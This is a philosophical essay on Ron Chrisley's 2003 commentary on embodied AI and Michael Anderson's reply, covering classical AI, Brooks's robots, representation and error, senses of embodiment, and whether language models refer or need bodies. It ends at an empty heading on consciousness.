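# Ron Chrisley's "Embodied artificial intelligence" and his view of what a body adds to AI

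## The 2003 exchange and the two approaches to AI behind it

Embodied AI is the approach that explains or builds intelligence through an agent's body and its interaction with its surroundings. Chrisley's *Embodied artificial intelligence* (2003) assesses that approach in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 149, issue 1, pages 131–150). It is a commentary on "Embodied Cognition: A field guide", a survey by Michael Anderson of the University of Maryland in the same issue (pages 91–130). Ron Chrisley is a philosopher who has also worked as an AI programmer and researcher at places including NASA Ames and Xerox PARC. According to AMLD's conference biography, *Ron Chrisley*, he was a lecturer in philosophy at the University of Sussex from 1992, received an Oxford doctorate in 1997, was a research fellow in AI at Birmingham from 2001 to 2003, and directed Sussex's Centre for Cognitive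 Science from 2003.

Two of the journal's review editors, Tony Cohn and Don Perlis, arranged the exchange, which ended with Anderson's reply, *Representations, symbols, and embodiment* (2003, pp. 151–156). This account relies on quotations and reports of Chrisley's article, many of them from that reply. Chrisley and Anderson were writing about a dispute, ongoing since the 1980s, between AI researchers who built reasoning programs and those who built robots.

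### Classical AI and the Cyc project

Classical AI is the attempt to produce intelligence by manipulating symbols according to explicit rules. The philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed it "Good Old-Fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in 1985. In the field guide, Anderson defines it by its commitments to representation, formal processing and explicit rules.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, give a small inference that illustrates all of them: countries have borders, Andorra is a country, so Andorra has borders. To reach the conclusion, a classical program needs representations, which are inner states that stand for Andorra, for being a country and for having borders. It also needs a rule, written out where a programmer can read it: from "every A has B" and "x is an A", derive "x has B". The program applies the rule by matching shapes. This processing is formal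 in the sense that no step depends on what the words mean, so the derivation would run exactly as before if "k7" replaced "Andorra" and "zib" replaced "country" throughout.

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, turned this way of working into a general claim, the physical symbol system hypothesis. It holds that a physical system that manipulates symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action. "Sufficient" means that a large enough system of this kind, suitably organised, could be intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, people included, will turn out to be such a system. Anderson points out that "symbol" covers only representations that play a particular role and undergo a particular set of operations, so a system can represent things without being a symbol system. "Physical" is a weak requirement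 that either silicon or neurons would meet, and the hypothesis gives no special place to limbs or senses.

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to try to give a system of this sort common sense. Its staff used a logical language to write down, mostly by hand, the facts that nobody bothers to publish. Lenat's (1995) examples include that a sleeping person cannot eat, that noses are normally visible but hearts are not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. By the mid-1990s Cyc held about a million such assertions.

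Cyc was given, as sentences, the facts about noses and peanut butter that a child learns by looking and eating. Lenat did not think this was much of a handicap. His 2023 paper with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus lists sixteen capabilities that a trustworthy general AI should have. Only one of them concerns having a body, and it also covers the use of language. It is qualified by the word "sufficiently" because Lenat and Marcus think many applications need little or no embodiment, movement or perception.

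Lenat had predicted that Cyc, once it knew enough, would learn for itself by reading and running scientific experiments, but it never reached that stage. Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, calls the project a failure and says it grew to roughly 30 million assertions after $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. Cycorp, the company behind it, now markets Cyc to businesses as reasoning software for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains. Researchers turned mainly to deep learning, in which a network learns its abilities from data. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's lukewarm reception may have been partly due to its being a closed system.

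### Brooks's criticism

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, started from a more practical problem, how to get a machine across a room. A classical robot repeats four stages: sense, model, plan and act. Sensors take readings, and a program turns them into a model, a symbolic description of what is where. A planner searches the model for a series of actions that would reach the goal, and the motors turn only after that. The best-known robot of this type was Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. Shakey worked in rooms that its makers had furnished with simple blocks, where little moved unless Shakey pushed it.

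In an ordinary corridor, the cycle's delays cause problems. Suppose that sensing and modelling take ten seconds and planning takes five. Someone walking at one metre per second will have gone fifteen metres before the robot starts to move, so it will steer around a spot the person has already left. A faster computer shortens the delay, but a plan usually has several steps, and the model becomes more out of date as the robot carries them out.

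The natural fix is for the robot to keep sensing while it carries out the plan and to make a new plan whenever something relevant has changed. But the robot then needs a way to tell what is relevant. Suppose the sensors report m facts, the memory holds n general facts and the plan has p steps. To check exhaustively, the robot must test whether each reported fact, combined with each general fact, disrupts each step of the plan, which takes m × n × p comparisons.

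Suppose a robot is about to leave a room. Its sensors report three facts: the floor is wet, the lamp is on and the door is open. Its memory holds four general facts: wet floors are slippery, open doors can swing shut, lamps give off heat, and people sit on chairs. Its plan has two steps, rolling to the door and going through it. Checking every combination of reported fact, general fact and step takes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 comparisons. The slippery floor matters for both steps and the swinging door for the second, so three comparisons are useful. The robot can't skip the other 21 unless something has already identified them. With a hundred reported facts, a ten-step plan and the million assertions that Cyc held in the mid-1990s, the robot would need a billion comparisons, and it would have to start again each time the scene changed.

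Nobody would build a program that compared everything with everything, and defenders of classical AI have ways to reduce the number of comparisons. One is to sort knowledge by context. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, advice about standing up and cheering holds at a football game but not in a lecture. But the program then has to work out which context it is in, and Lenat and Marcus list reasoning about contexts as one thing a trustworthy AI must be able to do. They also accept that an inference engine runs much too slowly if its language can express whatever English can, though they report that Cyc has ways around this. So I take the billion as a reason why a classical robot must be selective.

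 It leaves open whether good selection is possible.

Brooks's remedy was to drop the model. A robot that can look again whenever it needs a fact doesn't have to store it, and the world it looks at is never out of date. This is the idea behind the slogan that the world is its own best model. Brooks replaced the one long cycle with many short connections from sensors to motors, arranged in layers and all running at the same time. The lowest layer keeps the robot from bumping into things. Another makes it wander, and a third sends it towards distant places, while the lower layers keep running.

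Herbert, a robot that Brooks's laboratory built in the late 1980s to collect drink cans from offices, shows how far this can be taken. One part of the control system drove the robot until it stood in front of a can. That part sent no message to the arm. The arm's controller monitored the wheels and began to reach once they had stopped turning. The stationary wheels replaced the symbol that a classical robot would have stored to mean "there is a can in front of me".

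Collecting cans is a long way from general intelligent action, so Herbert does not refute Newell and Simon. It is good evidence for the more modest claim that a fair amount of competent behaviour does not need a central model. The method relies on the robot being able to look again at what matters, so it seems weakest when that is absent, as with a future event.

Brooks's robots are now part of AI's history too, but his approach did better commercially than Cyc's. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. *Enactive artificial intelligence* (Froese, 2008) traces two decades of research on embodiment back to Brooks's robotics of the late 1980s, and cites both Anderson and Chrisley on how the field developed. Engineers now often use "embodied AI" to mean simply AI for robots.

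### Anderson's physical grounding project

Anderson shares Brooks's interest in bodies but keeps representations. In the reply, Anderson argues that research on embodied cognition must eventually explain human intelligence, and he does not believe that anyone can do so without symbols. He expects that some of what researchers now attribute to symbol manipulation will turn out to be the work of specialised sensory and motor systems, but he thinks the ability to use symbols will remain a necessary part of the explanation. So, perhaps, will a "language of thought", an inner code structured like sentences. He suspects that the older bodily systems and the newer symbolic one affect each other. Some concepts would get their content from particular sensory-motor systems, and some of those systems would have come to draw on concepts.

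If AI keeps representations, something has to connect them to the world. The Andorra program would have run just as well on "k7" and "zib", so its rules alone cannot make one of its symbols stand for Andorra. Grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing it is about, and Anderson looks for it in perception and action. He distinguishes his concern from symbol grounding, the narrower problem of how a single symbol such as "chair" is linked to chairs. He puts what he calls the physical grounding project, the effort to show how the contents of thought depend on an agent's body and bodily experience, at the centre of the field.

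Chrisley disputed that choice. *Embodied AI as Science* shows how much of the classical picture can survive a focus on grounding. Even if the body gives representations their meaning, thinking can still be computation over them. The paper also notes that a later work rejected this focus as too narrow.

The field guide divides embodiment into four aspects: physiology, evolutionary history, practical activity, and social and cultural situation. Physiology is the most familiar. A creature that walks upright with its eyes on one side of its head has a use for "up" and "front" that a floating sphere would not. Evolutionary history matters if newer abilities grew out of older ones, as Anderson supposes when he ties concepts to sensory-motor systems. Practical activity, for Anderson, is what an agent does with the things around it, and it can be part of solving a problem. For example, someone who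 multiplies two long numbers on paper writes down the intermediate results and so has less to remember.

Anderson illustrates the social and cultural aspect with the example of a chair. Knowing what a chair is involves more than picking chairs out from other furniture. In the reply, he says we might reasonably suspect that a person who always sat on tables and ate off chairs had not acquired one or both of the concepts. A throne is also something to sit on, but who may sit on it depends on rank, which its shape does not reveal. In the field guide, Anderson remarked that a commoner who sat down on the king's throne must have misunderstood either "throne" or "chair". He meant the example to show that relations between concepts affect how people use them, and that one of the central functions of concepts is to guide behaviour as well as to organise what we perceive, but Chrisley read a good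 deal more into it.

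## Chrisley's objections to Anderson, and Anderson's replies

Chrisley took the remark about the throne as a sign that Anderson had tied thinking about a thing too closely to behaving properly towards it. He thought this view would make it impossible to be wrong about anything. He also objected to how central Anderson made grounding, and to one of Anderson's arguments against classical AI. Anderson replied that their disagreement about error was only apparent, but accepted that the one about grounding was probably real. He largely conceded the objection about classical AI.

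### Error and the throne

Anderson's view of meaning is pragmatist, which is to say that it ties what a symbol means to what people do with it. In a passage that Anderson quotes, Chrisley says this seems to imply that "appropriate behavior toward it is a requirement for representing it". Applied to the commoner, the argument runs as follows:

1. To think about a thing, a person must behave appropriately towards it.
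2. The commoner sits on the throne, which is not appropriate behaviour for a commoner.
3. So he is not thinking about the throne.
4. To be wrong about the throne, he would have to be thinking about it.
5. So he is not wrong about the throne.

Suppose he says "Anyone may sit here" as he sits down. Most people would call that a false statement about the throne. But if the argument is sound, he was either thinking about something else, such as an ordinary chair, and said something true, or he was thinking about nothing and said nothing. The same would apply to any mistake that leads someone to act badly. Chrisley concludes, again as Anderson quotes him, that "we could never be wrong". People are sometimes wrong, so a theory with this result can't be right.

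The conclusion follows from the premises, so Anderson has to reject one of them. He rejects the requirement of appropriate behaviour and denies ever holding it. He admits that the example was misleading, because the commoner might understand thrones and chairs perfectly well and sit down as a protest against the monarchy.

Anderson then distinguishes having a concept from referring to an object. To have the concept "throne" that everyone else has, a person may need to connect it in the right ways to other concepts, action and desire. Behaviour is evidence of those connections, but Anderson thinks it only has to be "rationally explicable". A child who handles a vase gently shows that he has the concept "breakable", and so does a child who smashes it because it would be fun to watch it break. The protesting commoner resembles the second child, since his protest makes sense only if he knows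 what a throne is.

For Anderson, referring to an object requires less. It depends on the continuing possibility of interacting with the object, whether or not the interaction is appropriate. A commoner who sincerely mistakes the throne for a public seat and sits on it has interacted with it, so his thought was about that object. He can be wrong about it even if he lacks the usual concept of a throne.

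That blocks the argument for beliefs about a particular object, but the reply seems weaker for general beliefs. Suppose the commoner, far from any palace, says "Thrones are for everyone." What he means depends on which concept he has. If his behaviour shows that he lacks the usual concept of a throne, he may mean only that large chairs are for everyone. That could be true, so Chrisley's problem would return. Anderson replies that behaviour is one consideration among others in deciding which concept a person has. One lapse would presumably not show that the commoner lacks the concept, though Anderson doesn't say how many would, and he grants that the details are delicate.

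### Error as failed action

Anderson still needed to explain how a thought can be about a thing and get it wrong. He relies on the guidance theory of representation, which he developed with the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg. In *A Brief Introduction to the Guidance Theory of Representation*, Rosenberg and Anderson (2004) define representation by use. An inner item, or token, represents a thing for an agent in certain circumstances if and only if the agent standardly uses the token in those circumstances to guide its actions with respect to that thing. "Standardly" means that the agent has an enduring conscious preference, or a conditioned reflex, for using the token this way. Actions include deliberate mental steps, such as deciding between two plans, if their results help direct movement.

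The phrase "with respect to" needs explaining too, or the definition would be circular. In the basic case, an action is taken with respect to whatever the agent is trying to change or control. Rosenberg and Anderson identify that thing by asking what the agent ultimately monitors to see how the action is going. An engineer who watches a gauge while adjusting an engine is monitoring the pressure in the engine, and uses the gauge only as an indicator.

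A representation is then in error, for a given action, if the action would fail because of the guidance the representation provides. Anderson and Chemero (2009), in *Affordances and Intentionality*, illustrate this with a computer that uses a string of characters on its disk to send documents to a particular printer. The last four characters sometimes make the computer order the printer to staple the pages, but the printer has no stapler. The string still represents that printer, because the computer uses it to direct commands there. It is in error because the order to staple would fail. Chrisley had thought that Anderson's view left no room for a representation to be wrong about something and still represent it.

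The agent can also notice such an error for itself. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Action guidance is not enough, representations need correspondence too*, explains why supporters of action-based theories count this as an advantage. If a representation is accurate because it corresponds to the world, an agent checking it seems to need a second representation of whether the first corresponds, a third to check the second, and so on. An agent that only has to notice a failed action avoids this regress.

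But a person can act successfully and still be wrong. If the commoner rests on the throne in an empty hall and then leaves, his action has succeeded, but he is mistaken about who may sit there. The philosopher Tom Roberts raised this difficulty with a laboratory example in *Guidance, Selection, and Representation* (2009). As Anderson and Chemero report, Roberts used the Titchener illusion, in which two equal discs look unequal because of the circles around them. In a 1995 experiment, Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale set out poker chips in this pattern and asked people to pick up the left chip if they thought the two were the same size and the right chip if they thought the sizes differed. People's choices showed that the illusion had fooled them, but as they reached, they opened their hands to fit the chip's real size. Roberts concluded that a representation can be wrong while the action succeeds.

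Anderson and Chemero answer that the participants performed two actions. A mistaken representation guided their choice of chip, and a separate, accurate one guided their grasp. They concede that the word "think" in the instructions complicates the example, since participants who chose by how the chips looked were following the instructions. If the instruction had been to choose the larger chip, the choice would clearly have failed, because neither was larger. They say a real counterexample would be a representation that is wrong even though every action it supports would succeed. The commoner's belief doesn't meet that standard, because it would get him into trouble on a day when the court was in the hall.

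This defence works, since the guidance theory does give Chrisley the possibility of error, but its notion of error is not quite the everyday one. Anderson and Chemero mention that people wearing a heavy backpack judge hills to be steeper, and that such misjudgements may even help by preparing the body for the effort. Rosenberg and Anderson call a representation wrong outright, and not just wrong for some action, only if the actions it guides would mostly fail. If the backpacker's judgement is useful for nearly everything he does on the hill, then it is wrong for drawing a map of the slope but not wrong outright. Most people, however, would say that the hill has a certain gradient and he has misjudged it.

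The guidance theory may also count too many things as representations. Gładziejewski argues that guiding action is not enough to make something a representation, which must also correspond to its object. His example, aimed at a closely related theory by Mark Bickhard, is a simulated creature that Randall Beer described in 2003. A small neural network moves the creature sideways so that it catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds. Beer found no internal state that reliably accompanied either shape, and concluded that the creature had no representations. Patterns of activity in the network still lead to one action or the other, so Bickhard's theory would count them as representations. The guidance theory might not, because it requires an agent to use tokens of one type regularly for one thing, and Beer's creature may have no such tokens.

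### Causal history and Swampman

In a note to his reply, Anderson also rejects the suggestion, which he attributes to Chrisley, that representation or grounding depends on a history of causal interaction with the thing represented. The note doesn't make clear whether Chrisley believed this or thought that Anderson's view led to it. The idea has some appeal because a person who thinks about Oxford University has usually been there, met someone from there or read about it, and it is natural to suppose that this contact makes the thought a thought about Oxford.

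Anderson's counterexample is Swampman, whom the philosopher Donald Davidson invented in 1987. In Anderson's version, an exact duplicate of a person forms by chance from a cloud of swamp gas. Its brain is in the same state as the original's, but it has had no contact with anything. Davidson held that such a creature could not mean anything by its words or have any thoughts. Anderson thinks that, except perhaps in some special cases, Swampman's thoughts are about the same things as the original's. If Swampman decided to visit Oxford, his inner states would guide him to the right city, which Anderson thinks is enough to make them about Oxford.

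People's intuitions about Swampman differ, so the case can't settle much alone. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, describes a conflict between the intuition that Swampman's states have content and the best theories that explain content by biological function, which normally depends on history. Lalor's compromise allows Swampman's states to have content, but only if there is a causal reason why the structures underlying them persist, and that reason gives those structures a function. So Anderson's intuition about Swampman is compatible with a theory in which causes still matter.

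Anderson, in *Representation, evolution, and embodiment*, offers better arguments. He points out that the history of a photograph settles what it shows. We might think a picture shows Pharaoh Ramses and learn from its origins that it shows Amenhotep. Skills don't work this way, since someone who can play the piano will not discover, by looking into how she learned, that she can really play the tuba instead. Anderson thinks concepts in general are like skills. He imagines that lightning wipes out an animal's concept of a water bug and a freak burst of gamma radiation rebuilds it half a second later. The animal deals with water bugs exactly as before, and it would be odd to insist that it can no longer represent them.

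He adds that people can think about fictions and future events, which don't appear to have affected them. This objection doesn't depend on freak radiation, and it is hard to answer if representation requires direct contact with the thing represented. A defender of causal history could reply that a thought about next week's meeting draws on the ideas of a week and a meeting, which the thinker acquired from past ones. So direct contact is not necessary, but history may still matter indirectly. Anderson himself groups memories of particular events with the photographs. Swampman may seem to remember his graduation, but he never had one, and such memories may be among the special cases that Anderson allowed for.

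### Grounding as the centre of the field

Chrisley thought that Anderson stayed too close to classical AI (GOFAI) by putting grounding at the centre of embodied AI (EAI). In the passage that Anderson quotes, he objects that this emphasises representational content, "as if EAI agreed with GOFAI that is where the action is". Classical AI explains intelligence in terms of representations, and many researchers in embodied AI think this is a mistake. If they may be right, the field can't be defined by the question of grounding, which assumes they are wrong.

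Herbert, the robot that collected drink cans, is a good test because it stored no symbol for a can that would need grounding. Anderson could try to include Herbert by using the guidance theory to argue that the signal from the stationary wheels may have represented the can, since the arm's controller regularly used it to guide the reach for a can. But Brooks used that signal to avoid having a representation, so counting it as one is the kind of result that worries Gładziejewski.

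Anderson replies that he made physical grounding central, that it is much broader than symbol grounding, and that Chrisley himself acknowledges this. He also admits that he returns to symbols often, perhaps more often than a supporter of embodied cognition should. He does so because he thinks nobody will explain human intelligence without symbols, which is also his reason for keeping representations at all.

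Neither point quite meets the objection. Physical grounding may be broader than symbol grounding, but it still concerns content. And even if symbols are necessary for human intelligence, they may not be what unites a field that also studies insects and can-collecting robots. Anderson and Anthony Chemero later wrote that not all animals have representations and that those that do may not need them for every action. In the same paper, they report disagreeing about whether the poker-chip task involves mental representation at all, which Chemero doubts. Since two researchers in the field can defend the guidance theory together and still disagree on this, content is a doubtful choice for the field's unifying theme.

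*Embodied AI as Science* mentions the rejection of Anderson's focus as too narrow but cites only Chrisley's commentary for it, so the rejection may not reflect the view of the field. Tom Ziemke, the cognitive scientist at the University of Skövde who wrote the paper in 2004, had written an encyclopedia article on embodiment with Chrisley in 2002 and thanks him for their collaboration.

Chrisley offers some evidence of his own. At a workshop on embodied AI, one speaker argued that even mathematical thinking depends on bodily experience. Right afterwards, another participant said that an air traffic controller's work was not embodied, and nobody pointed out the conflict for a long time. Experts who differ this much about what depends on the body are unlikely to share one central project, so his objection seems right. But grounding can still be the most important question for someone who, like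 Anderson, mainly wants to explain human thought.

### Beer cans and the location of symbols

Chrisley defends classical AI against a complaint in Anderson's field guide. Anderson thought some researchers in the classical tradition were trying to claim embodied research as their own by stretching the word "symbol" to cover every sort of state, conscious or unconscious, in the brain, the spine or the rest of the body. He asked what sense it made to locate a state of this kind, such as one that represents an action, outside the head.

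Critics also accuse classical AI of accepting multiple realisation, the thesis that the same mental state could exist in very different physical materials. Chrisley's example is a set of beer cans connected by strings. A standing can counts as 1 and a fallen can as 0, and the strings are tied so that one can falls only if two others have fallen. With enough switches like this, the cans could do what a digital computer does, though very slowly. They could derive that Andorra has borders, since patterns of cans can serve as the shapes that the program matches. If thinking is nothing more than the right operations on symbols, a large enough arrangement of cans could think.

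Chrisley points out that the two complaints conflict. Someone who believes beer cans could think has no reason to believe that symbols must be in the brain, and would not be puzzled by Anderson's question. In the passage Anderson quotes, Chrisley argues that anyone who understands how the stuff of the body can encode a representation inside the head also understands how it might do so outside the head.

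Anderson accepts this, writing "Of course, Chrisley is right". He attributes the problem to loose vocabulary, since the passage in the field guide had used "representation" and "symbol" interchangeably. He grants that any body might be able to encode symbols in the strict sense, but he thinks that this in fact happens only in the heads of some bodies.

The knee-jerk reflex can illustrate the distinction between symbols and other representations. When a tap below the kneecap stretches the thigh muscle, a nerve signal reaches the spinal cord, and the cord makes the muscle contract. The signal arguably represents the stretch. It would be a representation but not a symbol by Anderson's standard, because its role is fixed, whereas the symbol for Andorra could replace "x" in any number of rules.

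With the distinction in place, Anderson can restate his complaint in a form that the beer-can example doesn't answer. If every representation counts as a symbol, Newell and Simon's hypothesis is little more than the claim that intelligent systems have representations, and it loses the part about formal operations. Whether symbols occur only in heads is a question of fact, and Anderson supports his answer only by saying that it seems clear. He also concludes that having a mind is a property of whole organisms, but the distinction is not enough to support this. A defender of classical AI could agree that the signal in the spinal cord is not a symbol and say that this is why a reflex is not thinking.

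The beer-can argument therefore favours the classical side, but it removes only one bad argument against classical AI and doesn't show that symbols are enough for intelligence. Chrisley's objection about error also somewhat favours the classical side, because it challenges the attempt to explain thought through action, but the guidance theory greatly weakens this objection. The objection about grounding favours the embodied side, especially researchers such as Brooks, who rely on representations much less than Anderson does.

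## What having a body does and does not add

Being physical can't be what sets embodied AI apart, because a computer running Cyc is also a physical object, and so is a set of beer cans on strings. Ziemke makes this point in *Embodied AI as Science* and credits the fuller argument to *Embodiment*, an encyclopedia entry he wrote with Chrisley. Even someone who thinks the mind is purely computational accepts that a program has to run on something, and Newell and Simon named their hypothesis the "physical symbol system hypothesis". In 1999 the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier wrote that intelligence "requires a physical instantiation, a body". Only someone who believes in immaterial minds would deny that claim if it is taken literally.

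Using robots doesn't set embodied AI apart either, because classical AI also built them, including Shakey, which had wheels and a camera. Ziemke adds the later example of Reiter's Cognitive Robotics Group at the University of Toronto, which controlled real robots with the situation calculus, a logical language for describing what actions change. Few researchers in embodied AI would consider that work part of their field.

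A theory of embodied thought may not be enough to make a system embodied AI. A group at Berkeley that included George Lakoff held that all thought depends on the body, but it modelled this theory entirely in software. Requiring a robot as well as a theory leaves open how strong the theory must be. Reiter's robots satisfy a weak theory, on which the body merely connects thought to the world. Requiring the strong theory that all thinking depends on the body would exclude much of the field's work.

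### Five senses of embodiment

Ziemke distinguished five senses of "embodiment". He credits the list to the entry he wrote with Chrisley and to two papers of his own, so Chrisley presumably accepted something like it. The fuller definitions are in Ziemke's *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (2003). Ziemke's senses specify what kind of body, if any, a thinker needs, whereas Anderson's four aspects describe how a body shapes thought.

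The broadest sense of embodiment is structural coupling, which Tom Quick and colleagues defined precisely in 1999. A system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some of E's possible states can alter the state of X and some of X's possible states can alter the state of E. Their example is a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, which the wind acts on and which diverts the wind. A program and the files it edits also meet the definition, so a system can be embodied in this sense without a physical body. As Ziemke recognises, a sense this broad doesn't help much in understanding intelligence.

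Historical embodiment depends on a system's past. In Alexander Riegler's version, a system is embodied if it gained its competence in the environment where it developed. Riegler allows computer programs to qualify, provided they organised themselves and nobody explicitly designed them.

Physical embodiment requires a material body, which the outcrop also has. Brooks used a narrower version that also requires sensors and motors. Ziemke did not make this a separate sense because he found it hard to say how a sensor differs from any other channel through which the world affects a system. But without some such restriction, every computer would count as physically embodied.

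Organism-like embodiment requires a physical body that resembles a living one in form or senses. The resemblance can be slight, and a wheeled robot with its microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears is one of Ziemke's examples. The strictest sense applies only to living organisms, whose bodies produce and maintain themselves. A cell makes the molecules of the membrane that holds it together, but a car does not make car parts. Ziemke thought that only biological organisms had managed this so far, although he did not rule out artificial systems built from self-repairing materials. (The 2003 paper also has a social sense, about the part that posture and facial expression play in dealing with others.)

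Three systems show how much the senses of embodiment differ. The first is Shakey, and the second is Randall Beer's simulated creature, which catches circles and avoids diamonds. The third is a language-model agent, which is a language model that can issue commands, such as opening a file or running a test, and that receives the results before it produces the next command.

| Sense | Needs a physical body? | Shakey | Beer's creature | Language-model agent |
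| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Structural coupling | No | Yes | Yes, with a simulated world | Yes, with files and programs |
| Historical | No | No, people designed it | Yes, through artificial evolution | In part |
| Physical, with sensors and motors | Yes | Yes | No | No, unless it controls a robot |
| Organism-like | Yes | No | No | No |
| Living organism | Yes | No | No | No |

The agent's answer is "in part" because of how developers train it. It first learns to predict text that people wrote, and it has no effect on that text. Many developers then let it attempt tasks and reinforce whatever works, so it gains some of its competence by acting in the kind of environment where it will be used. The agent is therefore more embodied, in the historical sense, than Shakey.

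Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They think being embodied means continuing to help decide what one's own body is and does, and that a program unable to move through space might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot. They think existing robots and language models are not embodied in this sense, because engineers fix in advance what counts as an input or an action.

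The question of whether AI needs a body is too vague, because the answer depends on what "body" means and what the body is supposed to be needed for. People have claimed that a body is necessary for solving problems, for meaning, for having concepts like ours and for being conscious. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Problem solving

Not all problem solving needs a body with sensors and motors, since programs with neither write working software and prove theorems. Chrisley is not known to have claimed otherwise. In *Can GPTs be more than Stochastic Parrots?*, a talk at Sussex in October 2025, he accepted that language models' outputs are often correct and informative.

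A more modest claim is that the right body makes some problems easier. Lund, Webb and Hallam's robot, built in the 1990s to model how crickets move towards a song, is good evidence for this. Its microphones were spaced like a cricket's ears, and the spacing helped pick out the right sound frequencies, so the robot needed less internal processing. It had wheels instead of legs, which suggests that the benefit came from this one measurement rather than from a general likeness to an insect. A program could presumably have done the same filtering with more computation.

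A body also lets a machine choose what to observe. A robot can push a box to find out whether it is heavy. Beaulieu and Kriegman regard this as only a gain in efficiency, since a program without a body could learn the same causes and effects from a large enough set of recordings. One could test this by training two systems on equal amounts of data, one choosing its own actions and the other only watching, and then giving the second system more data. If it caught up, they would be right about that task. I expect they are right about many tasks, but recordings of how a wet plate presses on the fingers are scarce, and making them requires a body.

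Where a body does help, a simulated one may be enough. The roboticist Luc Steels warned against confusing a simulation of an aeroplane with the aeroplane. Ziemke agrees when it comes to engineering, but is less sure about the scientific study of minds. The cricket robot could respond to real cricket song, and another robot could navigate in the Tunisian desert where the ants it modelled live, so both physical robots were tested on the same problem as the animal. But robots that play language games with each other have bodies and surroundings quite unlike ours. Ziemke sees no strong reason why they must model human language better than simulated players, which researchers can run faster and more often.

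### Meaning

A program can get the right answer without its symbols being about anything, as the Andorra program would if its symbols were "k7" and "zib". Chrisley has addressed this problem for language models, starting with a narrow version of it. *understanding AI and its effects on society* quotes him as saying that before we ask whether a model knows what it is talking about, we should ask "whether it is talking about anything at all".

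His 2025 talk concerns reference to particular objects and events. A sentence such as "The library lift is out of order" normally refers to a particular lift. Chrisley argues that the causal and informational processes by which current language models produce a sentence often do not support the reference it appears to make. A caretaker normally puts up such a notice partly because the lift is broken, and would not have put it up if the lift were working. A model asked for a typical library notice might produce the same sentence whether or not the lift was working.

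Chrisley proposes that we either restrict language models to uses that suit what their words can do, or change the technology to add the missing informational relations. In the lift example, a connection to the fault log might be enough. If the log changes when the lift breaks down, and the model's output changes with the log, then the output depends on that particular lift. One could gather evidence of such a relation by changing the thing and seeing whether the words change. A fault log is not a body, and Chrisley's summary of the talk doesn't mention bodies.

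He does not think that such a connection would make the model understand what it says. He thinks a language model could be modified to have real linguistic understanding only if the changes made it a full agent and subject, and he is sceptical that this will happen soon. The summary leaves open whether a full agent would need a body. The proposal resembles the idea that Anderson attributed to him in 2003, that representation depends on a history of causal interaction, but here Chrisley applies it to text rather than thoughts.

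Ziemke's requirements for meaning are much stricter. He and Tom Froese argued in 2009 that a closed sensorimotor loop, in which a system's actions affect what it senses next, is necessary for meaning but not sufficient. They recall John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters without understanding any of them. Searle rejected the reply that the program would understand if it controlled a robot, because if a camera only sends in more characters, the man still has only characters and rules.

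According to Froese and Ziemke, robots lack the autonomy of living things. A bacterium has to keep itself alive, so sugar matters to it in a way that nothing matters to Shakey. Beaulieu and Kriegman make the same point with a phone. Its owner can program it to give more and more urgent warnings as the battery runs down, but if the battery runs out, the phone will work just as well once somebody plugs it in.

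I find this persuasive as an account of what it takes for something to matter to a system, but less persuasive as an account of reference. The notice can be about the lift even if the lift doesn't matter to whatever produced the notice. Ziemke admits that equating life with cognition partly dodges the question of what is special about human thought, since it makes bacteria cognitive too. He also argues that nobody can put autonomy into a machine from outside. That is hard to reconcile with his concession that artificial living systems may one day exist, unless such systems could somehow develop autonomy themselves.

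An old experiment by the cyberneticist Gordon Pask suggests how that might begin. Pask grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied current only to those whose output showed some sensitivity to vibration. The surviving circuits developed sound sensors, although nobody had designed their parts to detect sound. They were not autonomous in Ziemke's sense, because Pask still decided which sensitivity to reward, but they did gain a new way to sense their surroundings.

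### Human-like concepts

A machine might refer to things successfully and still think about them very differently from us. Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people build abstract concepts out of bodily ones, so that "grasping an idea" draws on the experience of grasping objects. Ziemke infers that a robot without a gripper could hardly understand the phrase. That seems too strong, because people born without hands understand it. A defender could say that these people have held things in other ways, but then the theory has to specify which bodily experiences count. Ziemke concedes that simply pointing to hands and legs doesn't explain why they would matter.

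The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued more broadly that a neural network with no up or down, front or back, or inside or outside would be so alien to us that it would almost certainly fail to generalise as we do. Barsalou (2026), in *Grounded Cognition*, gives the body a large role but not the only one, holding that thinking emerges when processes such as attention, memory and language interact with the senses, the body and the surroundings.

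Ziemke favours the more radical view that all human thinking, including mathematics, depends on the body. Programs that prove theorems do not refute this, because it is a claim about how people think, and a machine may reach the same theorem in another way. Comparing human concepts with those of a system that has learned only from text would help test Ziemke's view.

Qihui Xu and colleagues published a comparison of this kind in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They had language models rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated in two surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500. Some of the ratings were for qualities such as how emotional or concrete a word is. Others were for how strongly people experience what a word refers to through each sense, or through action with parts of the body such as the hand or foot. The models agreed with people most on the ratings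 that did not involve the senses or movement, less on the sensory ones, and least on those about movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on the visual ratings.

This is evidence that text leaves out part of human concepts, and leaves out most where the body is most involved. It doesn't show that only a body can supply the missing part, because images helped too, and a model can learn from images without a body. Ratings are also an indirect measure, since a model could misjudge how much people use their feet for something and still use the word correctly. A body would seem less necessary if later models closed the gap on movement with text and video alone, and more necessary if only models with robot experience closed it. The study does not test the claims about problem solving or consciousness, and it bears on meaning only indirectly, since a concept can differ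 from ours and still be about the same thing.

Chrisley's own view of concepts, interactive empiricism, is more limited than Ziemke's. He claims that having some concepts requires experience of interacting with the things they are about.

### Consciousness

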